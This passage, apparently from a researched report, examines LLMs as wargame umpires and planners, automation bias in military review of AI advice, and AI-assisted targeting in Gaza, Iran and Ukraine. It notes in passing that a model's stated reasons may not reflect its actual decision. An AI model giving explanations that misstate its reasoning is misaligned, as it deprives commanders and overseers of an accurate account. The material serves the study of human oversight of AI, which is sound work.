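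In one case the player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. The fixed rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set these numbers itself, it used a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed. The table shows how often this happened with each method. Epstein used Gemini and Claude Opus 5 as single judges and added models from two more companies for the panel.

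| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that differ from the fixed rules | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A formula | None | None |
| Adjustable rules | A formula, which one LLM may adjust | About 5% | 3–6% |
| Free judgment | One LLM | About 12% | 14–16% |
| Panel | The median of four LLMs | About 11% | Not measured |

When the LLMs were free to use their own judgment, they disagreed with their own earlier rulings slightly more often than with the rulebook. If a staff replayed a game with the same umpire, a plan that had succeeded before might therefore fail, and the staff might look for the reason in the plan rather than in the umpire's inconsistent rulings.

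The success rate doesn't show how many individual outcomes changed. The panel changed 40, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose by only 8. In a wargame of the river crossing, the plan could succeed equally often under two umpires even if the bridge assault worked under one and the feint worked under the other.

The lessons of the game can change as well. The exercise produced four published conclusions. One depended on 15 rulings, and for every umpire that was run twice, the number of games supporting it changed between runs. Another depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every umpire, except for one game in one repeat run.

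The LLMs also gave no useful warning of doubt. The models on the panel could answer that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The rulings they disagreed on most were no more likely than the others to differ from the fixed rules. A human umpire who doesn't know whether the bombardment stopped the reserves can tell the staff so and have them play out both outcomes.

Epstein's test can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. Fixed rules can be consistently wrong, and in this exercise they gave actions an average 74 percent chance of success when the players themselves had claimed 59 percent. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein works for the organisation that built the exercise. The exercise covered the Hugging Face incident and its investigation, not a military operation, so it is still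 unknown whether an LLM umpire would be as unstable when ruling on a military action such as a river crossing.

### When the checks share a blind spot

A wargame is a useful check on a plan because the umpire and the person playing the enemy may see what the planners missed. That advantage shrinks if one model writes the plan, plays the enemy and umpires. In Rivera's experiments the umpire was always GPT-3.5, so when GPT-3.5 also played the countries, it made every move and described the consequences.

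Suppose a plan requires a division to bridge a river that runs too fast for its equipment after heavy rain. Suppose also that the LLM that drafts the plan, the one that plays the enemy and the one that umpires each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw like this.

- If they err independently, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), as with the three staff sections that read the same report.
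- If they always err together, all three miss it 20 percent of the time. The second and third checks add nothing.
- If half of each one's misses come from a blind spot that all three share and the rest are independent, all three miss it about 10 percent of the time.

In the last case, each model shares only half of its errors with the others, but the chance that all of them miss a problem is more than twelve times as high as with independent checks.

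The commander needs to know how far she can trust a plan that has passed. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans contain a serious flaw and sound plans always pass. With independent checks, about 1 in 290 of the plans that reach her is flawed. With three copies that err together, about 1 in 13 is flawed, the same as if only one copy had checked the plan. In both cases, she would get the same briefing that the plan had survived a simulated enemy and an umpire's review.

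Copies of one model give varying answers, as the repeated runs show, so one may by chance include something another missed. But more runs can't reliably supply missing data, such as the speed of the current if no one has entered it. Using models from different companies should help with faults that come from training, but not with missing data, since they would all be given the same file. An engineer who measures the river is a more independent check than a fourth model. Human staffs share blind spots too, especially if they attended the same schools and read the same intelligence report, so three officers wouldn't get down to 0.8 percent either.

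### What a cheap game can teach

LLM games are easier to repeat than human games. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 people for 48 human games, while a headquarters with enough computing power could use LLMs to replay a river crossing overnight with fifty combinations of weather and enemy strength. The staff could change one condition at a time and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with human players because they remember the last game. LLM games also produce a written reason for every move, although Payne cautions that a model's stated reasons may not have informed its decision.

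Human wargames don't predict wars either. An American officer who plays the enemy is also guessing, and he knows that nobody will die. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their experts leaned towards a US perspective. An LLM might know an enemy's doctrine better than the officer does. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions and reviewed the reasoning, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its published policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But China's leaders might not follow that policy in a crisis.

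The lack of proven predictions is no reason to reject LLM games while accepting human ones. The value of either depends largely on how the staff uses the results. If the simulated enemy opens a dam upstream and floods the crossing site, the staff can check whether there is a dam and whether the enemy could reach it. The idea is useful whether a person or a model suggested it. If the staff instead reports that the enemy withdrew in 70 percent of runs, it is relying on the model to behave like the enemy, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of the model's behavior.

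Even as a source of ideas, these games have gaps. Payne's players never conceded anything, so staff looking for the point at which an enemy gives way would find no examples. Fixed menus of options also hide other moves. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 19 percent of the crisis answers. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time to propose conditional cooperation.

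Officers also get no training from a wargame in which an LLM plays every part, because they receive a report but don't practice carrying out the plan. When officers argue over a move, they find out what they disagree about, and Downes-Martin considers the reasoning behind players' decisions more valuable than the decisions. Officers could play the game themselves and still benefit from an LLM by using it beforehand to suggest enemy moves they might not think of.

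These experiments also measure only what models choose, not what a commander would do on their advice. Touchent's models advised a leader and Jensen's recommended an action, but no person received the advice. Rivera and colleagues worried that people might come to carry out such advice with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge, but testing this requires studies of human users, which their experiment did not include. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises. If the leader rejects every such recommendation, the recommendations do no direct harm. But hearing them often could make a threat seem like an ordinary option, a danger that Jensen and colleagues raise, and this could influence the leader even in a crisis where the model recommends restraint.

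## How people judge machine advice

People can follow or dismiss a machine's advice too readily, and both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, tracking and identification failures in the US Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

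Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. A headquarters can't avoid both just by telling its officers to trust the software more or to trust it less, because a warning that makes them doubt every recommendation also makes them reject good ones.

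### Routes from advice to deference

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission if he approves a bridging site because the software recommends it, although an engineer's report on his desk warns that the bank is too soft. He makes an error of omission if he never looks for enemy artillery because the software raised no alert. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that people defer because computers seem objective and precise, and because the brain saves effort when it can. Civilian research has found such deference. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to find information, cites research in which users followed AI advice against clear evidence, which left them and others worse off. It also cites a study of medical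 questions in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse.

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgments to stay close to the first proposal seen, which can come from a person or a machine. One measure of how much advice influences people is the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice. Suppose a planner expects a river crossing to take four hours, the software estimates eight, and he settles on seven. He has moved three hours across the four-hour gap between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. This calculation needs his own first estimate, so if he opens the software before making one, nobody can tell how much of his answer came from the machine.

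People may also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Suppose half of the software's recommendations agree with an officer's own view. If he accepts 90 percent of those and 40 percent of the others, he accepts 65 percent overall. He is mostly using the software to confirm his opinions, although his overall acceptance rate looks like healthy scepticism.

Rank also puts pressure on officers to accept a tool's advice. If a general has adopted the tool, a captain who questions its plan may seem to be questioning the general. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo, which requires metrics for how much the forces use AI, gives the captain another reason to accept the plan. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the resulting mistakes to senior leaders' decisions,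 not to automation bias in the operator.

Blame can have a similar effect because, as Amoroso and colleagues argue, an officer risks more of it by overriding the machine than by following it. If a wrong override brings her three times as much blame as a wrong approval, she minimizes her expected blame by overriding only when she is more than 75 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50 percent. She might therefore approve a plan she thinks is 60 percent likely to be wrong, even without automation bias. Dobos and colleagues add that deferring to a machine can protect people from guilt, an effect they call moral buffering.

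The military experiments described below measure automation bias and algorithm aversion. They do not isolate anchoring, selective acceptance, rank or blame, so the case for those four effects in a headquarters rests on civilian psychology, argument and observation of exercises. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied blame in a military setting by asking a representative sample of Americans how much they would blame drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians, with different levels of machine autonomy. The study measured public attitudes and did not test how fear of blame affects an officer's behavior.

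### The Army War College events

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises with the US Army War College, where both are on the faculty. In July 2025, officers in both exercises used Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game about US Army Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a solution. Its first recommendation ignored resource limits but looked valid, and the team adopted it. Thirty minutes into play, they realised the plan was flawed. One player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change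 course.

Wilcox and Metcalf see both anchoring and automation bias here. The player's remark fits automation bias well, because he made it after the team had found the evidence against the plan. The case for anchoring is weaker, since human staffs also get attached to bad first drafts. To separate the two, the organisers would have needed to give a second team the same flawed plan and present it as a colleague's work.

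Civilian users have similarly noticed problems with machine advice and deferred to it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people took quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips with an LLM that researchers had supplied with plausible false information. The people who relied on it most sometimes hesitated over the false information but accepted it. They also tended to skip understanding the task for themselves and to copy whole paragraphs.

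In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course drafted US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so there is little sign that it anchored them. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned. The lead facilitator said that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic. This suggests that AI did not cause the omission, though it did not correct it.

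Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about problems without precedent. In their view, a model trained on existing text can only extend past patterns. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article on how commanders observe, orient, decide and act, also describes machine logic as inductive and unsuited to the uncertainty of war. It too relies on argument rather than experiment.

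This claim is contested. Philosophers usually use "abduction" to mean inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. An LLM that suggests hidden trucks to explain an oversized fuel request is doing that, whether or not it does it well. The Taiwan case is also a poor test, because Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in US-China relations and would have appeared many times in a large training set. Donovan may have kept to the scenario and papers it was given.

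Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several newer models, so readers can infer little from the exercises about what current software would recommend. The exercises are more useful as evidence of how people judge machine advice, because a newer model can also produce a flawed plan that looks valid.

### Experiments with military subjects

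Much of the controlled research builds on Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, run in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

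People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The percentages count every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so they aren't error rates. When advice came from AI, people also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

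In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of civilians followed the advice when it was wrong.

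Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in practice rounds. The civilians identified 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and many people started using AI in between.

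The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when told that it was still being tested (8.5 versus 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, since testing should make advice more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The cadets couldn't check the claim about testing, and a supplier could make a similar claim about a planning tool.

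Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. They call this algorithm aversion, but they counted every round in which someone received correct advice and didn't switch answers. For cadets, that was 229 of 516 rounds, or nearly 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice if the advice was correct half the time. Given the cadets' practice scores, most of them had probably identified the aircraft correctly already and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in a first answer. The measure is therefore poor evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

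In an Australian experiment in 2024, Dobos and colleagues found that AI advice had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. The 81 officers watched video clips in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips had labels that imitated AI software, such as a box identifying an object, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers think the officers were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight.

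With 12 clips each, the officers made 972 decisions. If these were split evenly between correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, and about 90 percent of decisions were right, chance could easily produce a difference of four percentage points between two groups, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. In the fuller report on the experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own senses. A commander can't look at a plan and see whether it will work, so she may depend on advice more than the gunners did.

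The largest of these military experiments was published in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. More detailed information removed this difference.

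Shereshevsky says that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. His summary doesn't give the size of the difference. The result seriously challenges some writers' assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It doesn't show that the participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones, since a person who trusts AI less may reject more of both. An experiment also can't reproduce the pressures behind the very short reviews reported from Gaza.

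There may be another reason why these results don't carry over to planning. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If an officer refuses a strike, usually nothing happens, so refusal can feel safe. If a commander refuses the only plans she has, her division has no plan, so approval may feel safer. The same person could therefore be averse to AI when approving targets but defer to it when approving plans. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require officers to do both tasks with the same software.

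Surveys of attitudes can't settle the question either, because they measure what people say rather than what they do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers are closer than cadets to the people who run large headquarters. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical major war. The officers in the Donovan exercise had also been warned about AI, but they used it as soon as they were allowed.

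### What an approval rate hides

Suppose software drafts 100 plans, of which 97 are sound and 3 contain a serious flaw. The best tool in the DASH experiments performed about this well. The table compares three ways of reviewing the plans.

| Reviewer | Plans approved | Flaws caught | Sound plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Checks each plan | 93 | 2 | 5 | 94 |
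| Rejects seven plans at random | 93 | 0.2 on average | 6.8 on average | 90.4 on average |

The reviewer who approves every plan is right most often, although he contributes nothing. The reviewer who checks each plan is right less often because she wrongly rejects five sound ones. She and the reviewer who rejects plans at random both approve 93 plans, so their approval rates don't distinguish them.

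Calculating approval rates separately for sound and flawed plans shows the difference. The careful reviewer approves 92 of the 97 sound plans (94.8 percent) and one of the three flawed plans (33.3 percent), a gap of about 61.5 percentage points. The gap is zero for the other two reviewers because a plan's quality does not affect whether they approve it.

Research on civilian use of AI divides mistakes in the same way. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI decisions that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones that the person departs from. The careful reviewer's over-reliance is 33.3 percent and under-reliance is 5.2 percent. Subtracting their sum from 100 gives the same gap of 61.5 points.

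Overall accuracy hides this gap because sound plans are much more common than flawed ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which describes an experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, calculates accuracy as 0.75x + 0.25y, where x is the share of correct advice that people follow and y is the share of wrong advice that they override. For the 100 plans, the formula becomes 0.97x + 0.03y, so raising x by one point improves accuracy about 32 times as much as raising y by one point. An army that rewards reviewers for accuracy therefore mostly rewards them for approving plans.

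The careful reviewer prevents two flawed plans from going ahead but delays five sound ones, so she is worth having if a flawed plan does more than two and a half times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That is probably true of a river crossing that could destroy a battalion. For a routine supply run, an extra hour of delay might matter more than a small mistake in the plan.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* varied how an AI presented its advice. This changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct from flawed advice. *From Text to Trust* compared three ways of supporting people who were predicting incomes and repeat offending, and found no significant differences in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. These were not military tasks, but the results raise the possibility that more detailed information in the Israeli experiment made participants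 more willing to approve strikes without making them better at recognising bad ones.

Estimating how often a reviewer catches flawed plans requires testing her on more than a few of them. If she catches two out of three, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. If she catches 20 out of 30, the range narrows to about 47 to 83 percent. Detection is even harder to measure in real operations because no one may ever learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Exercises with known errors avoid this problem, but officers who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual.

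A more reliable tool can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an early tool drafts ten flawed plans in every hundred and reviewers catch eight, so two get through. If its successor drafts only three, but reviewers trust it more and catch only one, two still get through.

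### When staffs stop drafting plans

Reviewers may also become worse at finding flaws because they no longer write plans themselves. An officer who has had to move 300 vehicles over one bridge knows to ask who crosses first and where the others wait. Someone who has only read finished plans might not notice when a plan omits these details. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that officers who routinely leave their thinking to machines risk losing judgment that takes a career to build. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, that people will lose the ability to make ethical decisions because relying on machines deprives them of practice.

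Neither work measured such a loss. The experiments with cadets, gunners and Israeli personnel couldn't detect it either, because they didn't follow people over months or years of using AI. A direct test would have two groups of staffs, one that had planned with AI for a year and one that had not, find errors in plans without software, and compare their results.

Planning skills can also decline without AI, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned had found in US units by 2015. So if staffs plan badly in 2027, AI won't necessarily be the cause. To tell whether it is, the Army would need to measure how well staffs plan now without the tools.

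The temptation to stop drafting plans will grow if AI plans are good. The U.S. Army War College's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), the web page for a podcast with Wilcox and Metcalf, includes an unsigned reply to a listener about a recent academic exercise. In the exercise, an officer from another country had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The teams produced broadly similar results, though they emphasised different points and varied greatly in detail. The reply also includes a question about how people who increasingly use AI will still develop professional military judgment. If the agents' plans are about as good as human ones, a busy headquarters has little immediate reason to give its captains practice in drafting plans.

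Losing some skills may not matter much. Few people would object if officers became slower at adding up fuel by hand, provided the software did it reliably. Officers might also learn from reviewing far more plans than they could ever write, especially if someone told them afterwards which ones were flawed. But a staff can lose its software to jamming, or to a contract dispute like the one over Claude, and then have to plan without it. And if the staff can no longer draft a plan, its commander has nothing to replace one she rejects.

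Ordinary performance figures, such as overall accuracy, might not reveal the loss. Suppose the careful reviewer stops drafting plans, and a year later she catches only one of the three flawed plans instead of two. She has also come to trust the software more, so she wrongly rejects one sound plan instead of five. Her correct decisions have risen from 94 to 97, even though the gap between her approval rates for sound and flawed plans has fallen from about 61.5 percentage points to 32.

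## Human review under wartime time pressure

In wartime, people approve machine recommendations knowing that both mistakes and delays can kill. Most reporting on this process covers targeting, which links planning to execution, and very little covers courses of action. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, and the armed forces involved have released few records that could confirm or refute their accounts.

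Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is scarce by nature and time that superiors make scarce. The distinction helps in reading these reports because a general can lift a deadline set by a headquarters but can't extend the time before an incoming missile hits.

### Checking a missile warning

In nuclear early warning, leaders have less than 30 minutes to respond to a launch, and checking an AI system's alarm could use up the time that faster detection saves. Suppose today's sensors and analysts take five minutes to report a launch and officers take another five to confirm it. If an AI system reports the launch in one minute but officers need nine to confirm it, leaders gain no time to decide.

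Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect that verifying an alarm will be slow. A system's average accuracy doesn't reveal whether a particular alarm is correct. Researchers who deliberately altered the inputs of AI systems found that the systems made mistakes a human observer would easily avoid, so officers can't assume that an error will be obvious. And because the software's reasoning is opaque, officers may need extra time to understand why it raised the alarm.

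A warning system can have high average accuracy and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks for launches once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would give a false alarm roughly every two years. Even if a real attack came once a century and the system never missed one, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

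However, officers also have to verify warnings from existing sensors, so only the extra time needed to verify AI warnings counts against AI, and Amoroso and colleagues don't measure it. An alarm that just prompted officers to start their usual checks four minutes earlier could still help. Amoroso and colleagues show that AI doesn't automatically give officers more time, but they don't show that it can never do so.

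### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues cite Gaza as an example of a shortage of time imposed by superiors. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published investigations of the software that the Israeli military used to find bombing targets there, based largely on unnamed Israeli military sources. By their account, systems such as Gospel raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source complained that reviewers had no time to look closely at a target and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

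Another system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. A source told the magazines of normally spending about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The magazines also reported that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were marked in error, some of them with only a loose connection to militant groups or none. The figure of 100 targets comes from the 2023 investigation and the other two figures from the 2024 one, so multiplying 100 targets by 20 seconds would not give any reviewer's actual daily workload.

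If the account is accurate, what reviewers checked was an even bigger problem than how little time they took. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only for sex catches the ten women and approves the 90 wrongly marked men. Having 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would not help unless the reviewer also had something else to check. With an error rate of 10 percent, the chance of at least one wrong approval among 20 people is 88 percent. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a force that works this way accepts that wrongful strikes are virtually certain.

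The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people reviewed its output. Neither the directives nor a few anonymous accounts establish how long analysts spent on each target in practice. Review logs could settle that question, but they aren't public.

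### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The US military has been more open about using AI in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In a March video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. He said this let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons to attack them.

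Less is certain about the role of Claude, the Anthropic model connected to Maven. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites multiple unnamed sources who said that tools like Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. According to Futurism, the New York Times' sources said more mildly that Claude helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. A point of interest might be anything from a parked truck to a finished target recommendation, so the public can't tell how much work remained for people.

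Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans make the decisions and that AI does not make lethal ones. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Hegseth's statement therefore does not show how long a commander studied each target.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 in the first days. A commentary in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This is the average interval between strikes, not a measured review time. The two would match only if a single person had approved every strike that day, one after another. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each could spend almost 29 minutes on a target at the same overall pace.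 Teams may also have examined many of the targets before the war.

A US military spokesperson said that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes involved AI, no one can compare their error rate with that of other strikes to find out whether AI made strikes more or less accurate.

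### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) said the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment had indicated US responsibility within a week. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that the strike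 was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States had acted recklessly by failing to confirm that the building was a military objective. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. The finding of recklessness doesn't contradict him, because recklessness means taking a known risk without intending the result.

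It's harder to establish how the mistake happened, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. Cohen reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, and sources told The Straits Times that senior officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

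By their account, the error began years before the war. The school's site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes commercial satellite images that showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and entered them in an intelligence system, but it was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting the database. The Decoder identifies this database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and whose automated replacement is years late.

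As the war approached, Central Command's staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir, which supplies it, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study civilian surroundings before a strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site.

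AI's role in the strike remains unproven. Officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. Futurism reports a preliminary finding that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and no public evidence shows that Claude recommended it. But some of these anonymous officials may have had reasons to protect the programme, and the Airwars reply suggests that the military doesn't always record where it used AI.

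The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven is better supported, because several officials familiar with the investigation made it, but it concerns the staff's conduct rather than the software. Without Maven, the staff would still have had the wrong database entry. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. US forces have made comparable mistakes without Maven. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the October 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people about a year and a half before the Pentagon founded Maven.

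AI may still have contributed indirectly, by letting people prepare so many targets so quickly that they skipped checks they would otherwise have made. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. If comparing old and new images takes ten minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, which 21 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. The building was a fixed target that had stood behind its own wall since 2017, so on this account the time shortage came from the order.

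The UN mission's account complicates that conclusion. The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that was the reason for the strike, some of the urgency was natural, because the commander could have left. It would not explain why nobody had corrected the database in the preceding years.

Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software can do the kind of check that staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing. The number of wrong entries the tools miss is unknown, and staff who trust them completely could repeat the original mistake.

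### How much people can validate in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers platform, part of the country's Delta command system, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief asks at what point this validation becomes a fiction because analysts are too exhausted to meaningfully evaluate what they approve.

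Whether people can properly check Avengers' detections depends on staffing as well as volume. At one minute each, 12,000 detections take 200 hours, a week's work for five people. At ten minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, a week's work for 50. An army at war might be able to spare either number, but the article also reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. It gives no data on how long validators spend or how many false detections they catch, so it gives reason to suspect that people approve Avengers' output blindly but doesn't show that they do.

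Ukrainians who build drones also have doubts about automatic targeting. A developer named Matviyuk told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that it finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has changed a great deal since then, so those rates are probably out of date. They are still a reason to measure a system separately in the conditions that make it fail, since an average can hide a rate half as high.

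Both limits affect what a human reviewer can do. A person who validates detections can reject a false one but will never see the camouflaged gun that the software missed. Adding more validators would not help find missed targets.

### The case for speed

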